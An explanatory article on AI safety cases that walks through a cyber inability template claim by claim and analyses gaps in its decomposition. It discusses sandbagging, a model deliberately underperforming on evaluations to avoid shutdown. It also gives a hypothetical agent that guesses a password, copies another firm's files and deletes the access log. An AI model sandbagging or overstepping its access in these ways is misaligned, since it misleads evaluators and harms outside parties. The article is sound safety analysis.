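# Splitting an AI safety claim into sub-claims, and the risks the split leaves out

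## What a safety case is and how it divides a claim

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms write safety cases, often for a regulator, and since 2024 AI developers and governments have taken an interest in the method. The argument starts from one broad statement, the top-level claim, such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This claim is too broad to test directly, so the author divides it into narrower sub-claims, and divides those again, until each is specific enough for a test result or a document to support it. Even if every sub-claim is true, together they may not establish the top-level claim, and much of the dispute about AI safety cases is over whether they do.

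*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) names four components of a safety case. The objective defines what "safe enough" means, for example a probability below one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The argument explains why the system meets the objective, and the evidence supports the argument. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the system and how long the case remains valid. The burden of proof lies with the developer, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them. A developer who has followed every recommended procedure therefore has no safety case until it shows that those procedures make this system safe.

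### From Windscale to the oil platforms

The practice began in the British nuclear industry. In 1957 one of the plutonium-producing piles at Windscale caught fire and burned for several hours, and Nuclear Engineering International, in *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, traces the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate to that fire. The industry began writing safety cases for its designs after the accident, and legislation of 1965 made them compulsory, according to Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*. ("Assurance case" is the wider term, which also covers properties such as security.)

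Other industries followed, mostly after disasters of their own. In 1972 a UK government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods open. In 1974 an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and in 1976 a plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin. The European Community then began to require a "safety report" on such hazards. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. Rushby reports that reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade of the industry adopting safety cases, though other changes in those years may also have contributed. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work,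 although most practitioners believe that they do.

*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) compares practice in the British automotive, civil aviation, defence, nuclear, petrochemical and railway industries. It describes a shift over about twenty years from rules that prescribe a design to goals that the operator must show it has met. It also records the complaint that safety cases can encourage the box-ticking they were meant to replace.

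Early nuclear safety cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s the UK considered buying an American reactor design in which computers ran more of the plant, including the emergency shutdown. The engineers working on its safety case found no good way to bring computer systems into the narrative, so they required an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. This was slow to catch on. Rushby quotes three researchers who, as late as 1995, still had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the argument.

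### Why AI developers took it up

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, shares the features that had led other industries away from fixed rules. Buhl and colleagues point out that the technology changes faster than regulators can rewrite rules, and that a few companies have most of the expertise and can afford the work. Those companies already had safety frameworks, policies in which they set capability thresholds and promise stronger safeguards above them. A safety case would also have to justify the thresholds.

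Developers already test a system for dangerous capabilities and treat poor performance as grounds for releasing it. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, calls this an implicit argument for safety and gives two reasons for writing it out. People can then see exactly where they disagree, and they can work out where the argument will fail for later systems. The institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, made safety cases a research programme in 2024. It produced a worked template for cyber risk with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) published the template as *Safety case template for frontier AI*. By then, Google DeepMind had proposed safety cases for its future systems, and Anthropic had said that safety case methods inspired an update to its framework.

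Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), writing from the older field, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers mostly use safety cases to argue, at release, that tests have found nothing wrong. In aerospace, they say, the case rests on engineering decisions made throughout development, and test results are only one part of it. Buhl and colleagues do recommend that developers build the case during development and keep revising it after release, so the disagreement is more about how little AI researchers have so far worked out in detail than about the principle.

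Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, supplied the vocabulary that most of this work now uses. They sort arguments for the safety of an AI system into four types:

- An inability argument holds that the system lacks the capability to cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- A control argument holds that the system cannot cause the harm given the measures around it, such as monitoring, whatever it could do without them.
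- A trustworthiness argument holds that the system could cause the harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- A deference argument holds that the system is safe because AI advisers, at least as credible as human decision-makers, judge it to be.

They expect developers to rely on these arguments roughly in this order as systems grow more powerful. Goemans and colleagues built their template on inability because they considered it the simplest and best understood of the arguments. The AI Security Institute concedes that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger thresholds, so the argument is usable only for a limited time.

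Inability reasoning is still needed after that change, though, because a control argument has to show that users and AI systems are unable to get around the safeguards. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, a red team (a group that plays the attacker) lists strategies for causing harm, then designs proxy tasks so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies. The argument assumes that the red team is about as good at thinking of strategies as the system's real users. Clymer and colleagues admit that this is hard to justify, since a red team is unlikely to consider every strategy.

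### Claims, arguments and evidence

Most authors draw a safety case as a diagram. Claims Arguments Evidence, a notation from the British firm Adelard, uses three kinds of node: claims, the evidence at the bottom, and the arguments that connect one level with the next. "Argument" here has a narrow sense, a single step from a claim to whatever supports it. (Goal Structuring Notation, which came out of the University of York in the 1990s, draws much the same structure with goals, strategies and solutions in place of claims, arguments and evidence.)

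The examples below follow the cyber case.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement about the world that the author puts forward as true | "The system cannot make attackers more capable." |
| Evidence | Observable facts that support a claim | The system's scores on a set of tasks in finding software flaws |
| Decomposition | A step that replaces a claim with sub-claims about its parts | "No unacceptable cyber risk" becomes one sub-claim for each known route to harm. |
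| Substitution | A step that replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to test | "It is poor at finding flaws in real software" becomes "it fails this set of flaw-finding tasks." |
| Side-claim | The extra premise that licenses a step | "The tasks and test conditions are representative of real attacks." |
| Defeater | A stated reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them | "The testers may not have drawn out the system's full ability." |

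*Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) derives five standard steps, or building blocks, from an analysis of real cases. Two of them are decomposition and substitution. The other three make a vague claim precise, calculate one claim from others, and attach evidence to a claim. An author can decompose a claim in many ways. Rushby goes through Adelard's list, which includes division by component, by operating environment, by property (security into confidentiality, integrity and availability) and by phase of the system's life. He is surprised that the list omits division by hazard, which he calls one of the most common ways to structure such an argument. The cyber template also divides its claim this way, taking each route to harm in turn.

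Every one of these steps is either deductive or inductive. In a deductive step, the truth of everything below guarantees the claim above. An inductive step gives strong grounds for the claim and no guarantee. One of Rushby's examples shows how close together the two can lie. An engineer shows that part of an aircraft is safe on the ground, in the air and in transition between them, and concludes that it is safe. The conclusion follows only if the aircraft has no other operating modes. Call the three sub-claims S1, S2 and S3, the assumption K and the conclusion T:

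S1 and S2 and S3 and K, therefore T.

Stating K makes the step deductive, so a reviewer who doubts T has to find fault with one of the four premises. If the engineer leaves K out, the step is inductive no matter how thoroughly the three modes were tested, and a reviewer may never notice that K also needed checking.

In a decomposition, K is the completeness claim, the side-claim that the division has left out no part that matters. An engineer can check a list of aircraft modes for completeness against the design, because the designers decided what modes there would be. There is no equivalent design for checking a list of the ways people might misuse an AI system. Dividing a claim by risk also requires the premise that risks which are acceptable individually are acceptable in total. Goemans and colleagues assume this in a footnote to their introductory example.

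Buhl and colleagues want sub-claims that, if true, collectively imply the objective. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation is stricter. In *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), it wants sub-claims that are together equivalent to the claim above them, and it suggests that its inspectors check whether the sub-claims of any claim they care about are sufficient and complete. But the engineers who devised structured safety cases never expected them to be proofs. No one can test every path through even a moderately large program, so the step from test results to a claim about the program is inductive, and Rushby finds no generally accepted method for grading the strength of an inductive step. One recent school, Assurance 2.0, would make all the remaining steps deductive as far as possible, but in most cases reviewers still rely on judgement.

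### Three true sub-claims and a flooded house

A family going away for two weeks in January wants to be sure that the house will come to no harm, which is their top-level claim. They split it into three sub-claims: no burglar will get in, the oven will not start a fire, and the washing machine will not flood the kitchen. For evidence, they check every door and window, switch the oven off at the wall, and close the tap behind the washing machine.

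All three sub-claims turn out to be true. Nobody breaks in, nothing burns and the kitchen floor stays dry. But in the second week a pipe in the loft freezes and bursts, and the bedroom ceiling comes down.

The family had relied on an unstated side-claim that burglary, the oven and the washing machine were the only ways the house could come to harm. That side-claim was false, so the three sub-claims were not enough to support the top-level claim. A decomposition gap is a way for the top-level claim to be false even though every sub-claim is true, and the pipe was one. A broken lock would have been a different kind of failure, because it would have cast doubt on the first sub-claim, and a more careful check of the doors would have found it. More careful checks of the doors, the oven and the washing machine would not have led anyone to the pipe in the loft.

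## The cyber inability case, from top claim to test results

The family needed one step to get from its top-level claim to things it could check by hand. A developer who claims that a general-purpose AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk needs many more, and Goemans and colleagues laid them out level by level. Their template outlines an argument about a hypothetical system, and a developer would fill it in with test results and documents for a real one. They published it in November 2024 as a proof of concept and warned that some of its claims could turn out to be false. They did not think anyone could yet write a safety case covering all the risks of a frontier system over its whole life. They picked cyber risk because researchers already understood fairly well how the harm might come about.

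A claim of cyber inability no longer holds for leading models. Success on "apprentice" cyber tasks rose from roughly 10% to 50% in two years across more than 30 frontier systems, according to figures from the AI Security Institute in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026). The structure of the argument still applies beyond the systems of 2024, because developers take much the same steps whenever they reason from capability tests to safety.

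Each box in the template's diagram has a label that starts with C for a claim, A for an argument step, E for evidence or D for a defeater. The first digit gives the level, so C3.1 is a claim on the third level. An x after the point marks a side-claim. This section follows the branch from overall safety down to one kind of attacker, such as a data analyst with little or no knowledge of security. The question is whether the system could help that person find and exploit flaws in a power company's computers as well as someone with a year or more of experience in security could.

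### From overall safety to cyber risk

The objective, O, is the claim that the system is safe enough overall. Goemans and colleagues state it in words, without a numerical limit on the yearly chance of disaster. They argue that nobody can yet reliably evaluate frontier AI against such a number, and that tying test scores to one would suggest more rigour than the field has. They also leave the system's benefits out of the argument. Someone outside the safety case has to decide how much risk is acceptable given those benefits, and the developer then has to show that the system's risk stays within that level.

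Step A0 divides O by area of risk. One sub-claim covers cyber. Others could cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, or loss of control over the system. The side-claim for this step, C1.X, is that the list includes every major area of risk and that the risks are acceptable in total. According to the paper, developers will probably support C1.X mainly with assessments by third parties, including governments. The paper also mentions two standard engineering methods for finding hazards, System-Theoretic Process Analysis and Failure Modes and Effect Analysis, but applies neither, because the overall objective and every area except cyber are outside the template's scope. The AI Security Institute adds that a full case would need arguments about the developer as an organisation, for example that it has a sound safety culture and appropriately trained staff.

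C1.1 is the claim that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Cyber risk here includes injury, damage to property or the environment, and interference with fundamental rights, as long as a cyberattack is the cause. In a real safety case, the developer would also specify details of the deployment, such as whether everyone gets access at once or in stages, and whether the system stays on the developer's servers or is released for anyone to download. A developer cannot recall a system that people have already copied, so making the safety case for an open release takes more foresight about how people might misuse it.

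### Known attacks and new ones

Step A1 splits C1.1 into two sub-claims by kind of attack. Conventional cyberattacks use techniques that defenders already see and understand well. Novel cyberattacks are possible future attacks that would use speculative AI capabilities and unknown methods. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), which uses the template as its worked example, gives the wording of both sub-claims. C2.1 states that the system "would not uplift threat actors using conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting", even without safeguards. C2.2 states that it "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks".

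In C2.1, to "uplift" a threat actor (a person or group that might attack) means to raise it to the level of a more capable class of attacker. A "realistic setting" includes whatever a real user could plausibly add to the system, such as better prompts, software tools, extra training, computing power and internet access, so testing the system without these additions would not be enough.

The side-claim C2.x is that conventional and novel attacks together cover every cyberattack that could make the system unacceptably risky. The paper treats the two categories as opposites, so it considers C2.x logically true and leaves it as an assumption.

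They separate novel attacks from conventional ones because a test requires a known task. For conventional attacks, a developer can list the most relevant routes to harm from past experience and test the system on each. Nobody can write a test for an attack method nobody has thought of, so they propose that the developer watch for novel attacks after release and respond when one appears. They note that no language model released by then had led to a novel cyberattack, and they regard it as speculative whether later systems would.

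The first piece of evidence is of adequate monitoring (E2.1). The developer tracks how people use the system, including the products others build on it, and the wider threat landscape. It would probably work with specialist firms and government bodies. It could also join an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which organisations warn one another of threats, and regularly review research on new attacks.

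If the monitoring turns up a new risk, the developer follows a revision protocol (E2.2). This policy document, attached to the safety case, sets out how the developer will re-examine the argument to check that the risk is still acceptable. If a major risk emerges too quickly for that, the developer follows an emergency protocol (E2.3), which describes the procedure and technical means for promptly taking the system offline once there is evidence that the safety case is failing.

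C2.2 therefore depends on what the developer would do, not on the system's inability. Barrett and colleagues describe this part of the template as a control mechanism. Feakins and colleagues criticize the diagram for joining C2.2 directly to its evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

Barrett and colleagues sketched such an argument with invented figures. Monitoring detects any new type of attack within one day. The developer revises the safety case within the next five days and, if the top-level claim no longer holds, takes the system offline within one more day. An attack made possible by the system could therefore do harm for seven days. To bound that harm, they add a claim that no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion in losses in the seven days after its detection, and infer that an AI-aided attack would not either. They do not present this as a strong argument,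 and they raise doubts about it themselves.

Goemans and colleagues attach two defeaters to C2.2. The first, D2.1, is that harm could occur before anyone monitoring can notice it and respond. For an openly released system, monitoring may also fail to catch harmful downstream uses in time. Barrett and colleagues think a similar doubt about one-day detection would probably stand, because attackers work to avoid detection and have sometimes exploited flaws for long periods before anyone noticed. They cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and Pegasus, spyware for mobile phones.

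The other defeater, D2.2, is that a developer has strong incentives not to carry out the most extreme steps in its emergency protocol, because shutting a system down or withdrawing it from the market is expensive. Goemans and colleagues do not work out an answer to either defeater, but they say a comprehensive safety case should state what the developer has done about each.

### One risk model out of many

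Step A2 divides C2.1, the claim about conventional attacks, into risk models, numbered C3.1 to C3.n. Each combines a threat actor, a harm vector and a target. The authors rank threat actors in seven tiers:

1. non-technical novice
2. technical non-expert
3. cybersecurity apprentice
4. cybersecurity practitioner
5. cybersecurity expert
6. moderately well-resourced nation state
7. well-resourced nation state

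The example harm vectors are finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker in), writing malware, and spear phishing, which means using personal information to trick someone into giving away secrets. The targets range from "soft" ones to critical national infrastructure that its operators continuously harden against attack.

Even these examples give dozens of combinations, and the list of harm vectors is open-ended. The authors want developers to look for all the unacceptable risk models but test at least the "easiest" ones, where the least sophisticated capabilities could cause harm. They reason that a system that cannot help with a basic attack is unlikely to be a serious concern for a harder one. This inductive step lets a short list of tests stand in for a long list of risks, but it doesn't rule out the untested ones.

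C3.1 is the claim that the system cannot uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. It covers the only risk model that the template develops down to test results. The non-expert has some technical background, like a data analyst or an engineer, but little or no knowledge of cybersecurity. "Cannot uplift" means that the system cannot bring this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or higher. An apprentice is someone with one to three years of professional experience, a less skilled hacker for hire, or an opportunistic criminal. Both the non-expert and the apprentice have up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend on an operation, along with commercial AI models and basic AI tools, so the difference between them is skill. Critical national infrastructure includes energy, water, transport, health and telecommunications,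 as well as private assets with similar security standards.

The side-claim C3.x is that the developer has selected the right risk models. The developer can support this with risk modelling by authoritative third parties or by asking outsiders to validate its own (E3.1). The paper's examples come mainly from published research on the theft of AI models and from advice by the AI Security Institute.

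The defeater here, D3.1, is that governments may keep some methods of attack secret for national security reasons. A developer who works only from public sources could then leave out a risk model they have no way of knowing about. The paper suggests working with government, especially the national cybersecurity authorities, which may know of such methods. This is only the outline of a remedy, but it is more than the paper offers for D2.1 and D2.2.

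### From the risk model to capture-the-flag tasks

Step A3 replaces the claim about real attacks with claims about proxy tasks, because testers can't have a data analyst attack a real power grid to test C3.1. Proxy tasks are concrete tests on which performance should correlate with the real-world capability. Step A3 also separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, so C4.1 covers a set of discovery tasks and C4.2 covers a set of exploitation tasks. Each set has score thresholds that correspond to the tiers of threat actor.

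The tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, exercises that assess cybersecurity skills. The organiser hides a "flag", usually a random string of characters, in a computer system, and whoever retrieves it has solved the task. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so a program can mark it quickly. Test designers can make the tasks as easy or as hard as they like, and can usually convert even a complex multi-stage attack into this form.

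In the easiest discovery tasks, the system gets a brief description of a known flaw and has to find it in the code. Harder tasks involve flaws that existing tools could also find, and the hardest involve complex new flaws that such tools would miss. A developer could take some of the tasks from public collections such as Cybench. The exploitation tasks measure basic skill in attacking websites and operating systems.

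C4.x is the side-claim that the tasks and thresholds are adequate, so that a system which stays below the thresholds gives no reason to worry about C3.1. No evidence is attached directly to this side-claim. It is treated as needing its own argument, and step A4 splits it into C5.1, on the tasks, and C5.2, on the thresholds.

To support C5.1, the developer has to show that the tasks are strong indicators of whether the system could help a non-expert find flaws in infrastructure under realistic conditions. The tasks may resemble the steps of a real attack or predict success in those steps for some other reason. Showing this remains difficult. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that performance on proxy tasks does not always predict real-world outcomes, particularly when people and AI systems work together. It proposes measuring how similar each proxy is to the real task and requiring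 proof of predictive power before extending a result to less similar tasks. Its example of a minimum is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results on tasks that were not used to fit the prediction.

C5.2 depends on knowing how well people in each tier do without help from the AI system. Ideally, the developer gives the same tasks to real non-experts and apprentices, who may use only an internet search, and sets the thresholds by their scores. In an invented example, non-experts solve an average of 5 of the 40 tasks in the discovery set and apprentices solve 14, so the score of interest is 14. The paper acknowledges that volunteers in such experiments may lack the motivation of real attackers or work under different practical constraints.

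Experiments like these and expert estimates are evidence for both claims (E5.1 and E5.2). The paper also suggests studying how well people can forecast whether test results will carry over to untested conditions.

Two defeaters apply at this level. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks on which the system does badly (D5.1). Adding up scores within or between the task sets may also not capture the system's full ability, because skills can interact (D5.2). The paper suggests validating the tasks externally or following a shared standard for writing them. It assumes side-claim C5.x, that tasks and thresholds are the only aspects whose adequacy matters.

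### Running the tests

A system can score differently on the same task under different conditions, so the template has a level for evaluation set-ups (C6.1 to C6.n). Goemans and colleagues describe three. In a fully automated evaluation, the system works alone and a program marks the result. In an automated evaluation with human oversight, a person can give the system hints or adjust its tools, and the developer can vary this help to find the least the system needs to succeed. In a human uplift study, testers randomly assign people to attempt the tasks with or without the system, and compare the results.

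Uplift studies are the most direct way to find out whether the system lowers the skill an attacker needs, but they are expensive and hard to design well. They can also miss an indirect route to harm. Someone with technical skill might build an agent, a program that uses the system to act with some independence, and the agent might be more capable than a person who only chats with the system. Automated evaluations cover this route. Side-claim C6.x is that the chosen set-ups adequately address the risk model, and expert input (E6.1) would support it. Experts might document existing practice, examine what each set-up can show, or validate the choice from outside.

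Step A6 replaces the claim about the system's ability with a claim about a test result. The new claim, C7.1, is that in automated evaluations with human oversight, the system "did not score higher than the Cybersecurity Apprentice baseline". In the invented example, a system that solved 9 of the 40 tasks would satisfy C7.1. A system that solved exactly 14 would also satisfy it, even though it would have matched the apprentices and C3.1 is meant to rule out uplift to their level. The evidence, E7.1, is the result and a second review, which guards against mistakes in running or interpreting the test.

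### Why a low score may mislead

A system may score 9 because 9 is the most it can do, or because the testers did not draw out its full abilities. Drawing them out is usually called "elicitation", and side-claim C7.x is that the testers did this as well as the risk model requires. What counts as adequate elicitation depends on the set-up. In a human uplift study, for instance, the participants need the skill and determination of the attackers they represent. For automated evaluations with human oversight, step A7 divides C7.x into two sub-claims, one for each way elicitation might fail.

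C8.1 rules out prosaic underelicitation, where the testers put in less effort than the attacker in the risk model foreseeably would. The required effort rises with the tier of the attacker. A non-expert will probably do little to improve the system, so limited elicitation may be enough. For the most capable attackers, testers would have to use the best methods known, including tools such as a web browser, software that lets the system act in many steps, and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). They would repeat the process on practice tasks until they no longer saw spurious failures and further work brought little improvement.

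As evidence for C8.1, the developer documents the process and has outsiders review the report along with transcripts of individual test runs. It can also show that it followed published guidelines and that its management processes passed an audit (E8.1). It can follow public rankings and technical forums to see how people are improving similar systems (E8.2), and use fine-tuning results as further evidence (E8.3). But some people will keep their improvements to themselves (D8.1). A nation state may also get more out of fine-tuning than the testers did because it has better training data, such as a private database of vulnerabilities (D8.2). The paper recommends conservative thresholds to address both doubts, so that a somewhat stronger system in an attacker's hands would still fall short of a dangerous level.

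C8.2 is the claim that the system is not sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming for strategic reasons, such as to avoid being shut down. The authors considered the frontier models of 2024 very unlikely to be capable of this. Fine-tuning provides some assurance too. A system hiding an ability would have to keep failing while it trained on examples of success, and the authors cite research suggesting that it could not do so without a sudden and large jump in capability. The possibility of such a jump is the defeater D8.3, and a developer can look for signs of it in how performance grows across a family of models. Fine-tuning may also fail for ordinary reasons, because the examples are poor ones for that model or because what it learns from them does not carry over to new tasks.

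The last side-claim, C8.x, is that prosaic underelicitation and sandbagging are the only key sources of underelicitation. The authors leave it as an assumption.

### The side-claims that carry the result upwards

The test result supports C7.1 directly. Every claim above it on this branch depends on a series of inferences, which have the same form as the aircraft example:

- C7.1 and C7.x, therefore C6.1.
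- C6.1 to C6.n and C6.x, therefore C4.1.
- C4.1 and C4.2 and C4.x, therefore C3.1.
- C3.1 to C3.n and C3.x, therefore C2.1.
- C2.1 and C2.2 and C2.x, therefore C1.1.

In the invented example, the result of 9 solved tasks out of 40 thus helps support the claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The side-claims are supported in different ways. C5.x and C8.x are not in the series because they justify the arguments for C4.x and C7.x. C1.X belongs to the step above C1.1.

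| Side-claim | Content | Support in the template |
|---|---|---|
| C1.X | The list includes every major area of risk, and the risks are acceptable in total. | Outside the template's scope; the authors suggest third-party assessments or hazard analysis as evidence. |
| C2.x | Conventional and novel attacks cover all cyberattacks that matter. | Assumption; the authors consider it logically true. |
| C3.x | The developer has selected the right risk models. | Evidence: risk modelling or validation by outsiders (E3.1) |
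| C4.x | The proxy tasks and thresholds are adequate. | Further breakdown into tasks (C5.1) and thresholds (C5.2) |
| C5.x | Tasks and thresholds are the only aspects that matter for adequacy. | Assumption |
| C6.x | The evaluation set-ups adequately address the risk model. | Evidence: expert input (E6.1) |
| C7.x | The testers drew out the system's abilities as fully as the risk model requires. | Further breakdown into prosaic underelicitation (C8.1) and sandbagging (C8.2) |
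| C8.x | Those two are the only key sources of underelicitation. | Assumption |

The authors explain why they think C2.x needs no evidence, but they give no such explanation for C5.x or C8.x. Breaking down a side-claim also produces another side-claim, since the breakdown of C4.x depends on C5.x and the breakdown of C7.x depends on C8.x.

In their conclusion, Goemans and colleagues write that it is hard to assert that any safety analysis of a frontier AI system is complete, because these systems are opaque and open-ended and can act in a very large number of ways. The questions that often remain open include whether the developer has identified all the relevant risk models and how many evaluation set-ups are enough. They call dealing with this uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases" and leave it to future research, which might look for ways to combine several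 inadequate sources of evidence into an adequate one, or to update a safety assessment as new evidence comes in.

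## What a decomposition assumes and how gaps arise

A list of risk models supports a claim about total risk only if two further premises hold: the list leaves out no important route to harm, and the listed risks are acceptable together. Let T be the claim that the total risk is acceptable, and let each of the sub-claims S1 to Sn state that one route to harm carries an acceptable risk. The full argument is:

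S1 and S2 and … and Sn and K1 and K2, therefore T.

K1 is the completeness claim. K2 is joint acceptability, the premise that if each listed risk is acceptable by itself, all of them together are acceptable.

The family with the frozen pipe relied on a false K1. K2 can be false for a computer program that has to respond within 10 milliseconds and runs three stages in sequence. If each stage takes just under 10 milliseconds, every stage is within the limit but the program takes almost 30. Limits of 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds would be enough if passing data between the stages takes no more than the remaining millisecond. Some properties need no such budget. For example, a program never divides by zero if none of its components ever does.

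Bloomfield and Netkachova's decomposition block includes a side-claim that states these conditions. The side-claim and the sub-claims together must guarantee the claim above them, so the side-claim's content depends on the property in question and on how the parts fit together. In practice, authors often leave the side-claim out. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which influenced the cyber template, often omits side-claims from its outlines to save space, but notes that a real application would have to detail and justify them.

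Goemans and colleagues write down a side-claim for each decomposition, but only the top-level one, C1.X, contains both premises. C2.x and C3.x leave out joint acceptability.

### Faulty reasoning in published safety cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) points out that when a system fails, the engineers either had foreseen the event and judged it rare enough to accept, or had not foreseen it. If they had not foreseen it, the safety case was defective, because its estimate of total risk included only foreseen events.

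They then looked for faulty reasoning in three safety cases, chosen from eight publicly available ones. Two authors read each case separately, then agreed on a joint list. They found 29 fallacies in nine pages of a case for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, and 14 in two pages of a case for running European air traffic as a single system. They found only two in a 22-page case for a Swiss store of radioactive waste.

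These numbers don't give a fallacy rate for finished safety cases, since both aviation cases were preliminary. Most of the fallacies were not decomposition gaps. In 16 of the 29 fallacies in the aircraft-spacing case, the evidence did not support the claim it was attached to. Only 4 of the 29 were found by both readers, partly because one reader stopped marking an inference that kept recurring. But the air traffic and waste cases each contain a fault in how the problem was divided, and the same faults can occur in the cyber template.

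### Six kinds of gap

Gaps in the template fall into six kinds. A single oversight can fit more than one row.

| Kind of gap | Premise that fails | Where in the template | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing branch | Completeness | C3.x, the selection of risk models | How did the developer search for other routes, and which ones did it reject? |
| Sub-claim narrower than its label | Completeness | C2.1, conventional attacks | With its definitions written out, does the sub-claim cover everything its label covers? |
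| Aggregation | Joint acceptability | A2, the split into risk models | If every sub-claim were only just true, would the claim above still be true? |
| Interaction | Joint acceptability | C3.1 to C3.n, the risk models | Could an attacker use a gain from one branch to succeed in another? |
| Reliance on the "easiest" cases | Completeness | A2, the choice of what to test | Could a system fail the easy cases and succeed at a harder one? |
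| Boundary too tight | Completeness | C1.1, the deployment claim | Could the harm occur with other equipment, in another place or at a later date? |

### A missing branch

Goemans and colleagues define a cyberattack as malicious activity that attempts to collect, disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy information or the systems that hold it. An attacker who takes down a hospital's booking site by flooding it with requests from rented machines meets this definition, because the attack denies people a service. It requires no flaw in the site, no malware on it and no deceived employee, so a developer who treated the template's three example harm vectors as the whole list would have no risk model for this attack. Goemans and colleagues offer the three only as examples, but they don't prescribe a way to find the rest.

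A developer might defend the list by saying that nobody has found any other credible route. Greenwell and colleagues call this "arguing from ignorance" if the developer cites no effort to find one. The reasoning is sound if the developer searched exhaustively enough and found nothing. So the evidence for C3.x has to describe the search as well as the resulting list.

The developer should also record what it rejected. In the Swiss waste case, a panel of experts decided which scenarios to analyse. Greenwell and colleagues thought the case should have named some of the excluded scenarios and explained why they were excluded. For the cyber template, a developer might note that it considered flooding attacks and dropped them because attackers can already buy them cheaply. A reviewer can dispute that reason. If the developer publishes only the final list, the reviewer cannot tell a rejected route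 from one that nobody thought of. A catch-all sub-claim about "all other routes" would complete the diagram, but supporting it would require the same search for routes.

### A sub-claim narrower than its label

As Goemans and colleagues define them, the two categories in step A1, conventional and novel attacks, do not cover every attack. A technique that researchers have published but no attacker has yet used is neither "currently observed" nor "currently unknown", so it fits neither definition. Defining "novel" simply as "not conventional" would fix this.

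The sub-claims beneath those labels still leave out some risks. C2.1 concerns only uplift to threat actors. It states that no person or organisation in the seven tiers could use the system to move up a tier with known methods.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to finish a report, and some of the data is on another firm's server. The agent guesses the administrator's password, copies the files and deletes the access log. Guessing passwords is a well-understood method, so the attack is not novel and C2.2 does not cover it. No threat actor used the system to attack anyone, and nobody moved up a tier, so C2.1 is still true. If the system is prone to doing this, it may pose an unacceptable cyber risk even though both sub-claims are true.

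| | A threat actor uses the system to attack | The system attacks on its own initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Known methods | C2.1, if the attacker moves up a tier | Neither sub-claim |
| New methods | C2.2 | C2.2 |

The template's branch for novel attacks could cover an agent that guesses passwords without permission, but with weaker evidence than the developer could easily get. Goemans and colleagues describe novel attacks as new forms of AI-enabled attack that do not resemble known ones, and a defender of the template could argue that an attack with no human attacker behind it fits that description. But this branch relies on monitoring after release, and a developer can test for the password guessing in advance.

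A better answer is that such attacks belong to the loss-of-control branch of the overall case. The definition of a cyberattack allows this, since it requires "malicious" activity and an agent finishing a report may have no malice. The possible gap is then in how the overall case divides risks between its branches. Whoever supports C1.X has to check that the loss-of-control branch includes ordinary break-ins by an agent, because the people writing each branch may have assumed that the other covers them.

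The omission may not matter much for a weak system. A system that solves 9 of the 40 discovery tasks in the invented example is unlikely to break into a power company by itself. But the template does not include this argument, and its thresholds would not establish it. The thresholds are set relative to an apprentice, and an agent well below that level could still damage a poorly protected target, especially if thousands of copies were running.

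The definition of uplift leaves two more gaps in the branch for human attackers. First, it doesn't account for attack volume. A criminal who goes from sending 50 tailored phishing messages a week to 10,000 is more dangerous, but may have the same skill and so remain in the same tier. Second, no tier lies above the well-resourced nation state, so helping such a state never counts as uplift, however much the system helps.

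Goemans and colleagues list both autonomous action and larger or more frequent attacks as subjects for future research. They called the autonomous capabilities speculative in 2024, before AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026.

To close the gap, a developer could add a sub-claim about attacks that the system starts itself, or reword C2.1 to say that the system would not materially increase the harm from conventional attacks, whoever or whatever carries them out. Either change makes the case harder to support. A developer can measure uplift by a tier against human scores, but a claim about total harm also requires evidence about how often attacks would happen and how the system behaves when nobody has asked it to attack.

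### Risks that add up

Suppose a developer accepts a chance of up to 1% per year of a serious attack, and each of five risk models carries a 0.8% chance. Five sub-claims, each stating that one of these risks is below 1%, are then all true. But if the risks are independent, the chance of a year without an attack is 0.992⁵, or about 96.1%, so the chance of at least one attack is about 3.9%, nearly four times the limit.

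Real risk models are unlikely to be independent, because the same AI system is behind all of them. The chance of at least one attack in a given year could be anywhere from 0.8%, if all five attacks always came in the same year, to 4%, if no two ever did. The lower figure is not much safer, because the attacks would come five at a time and the average number per year is 0.04 in every case.

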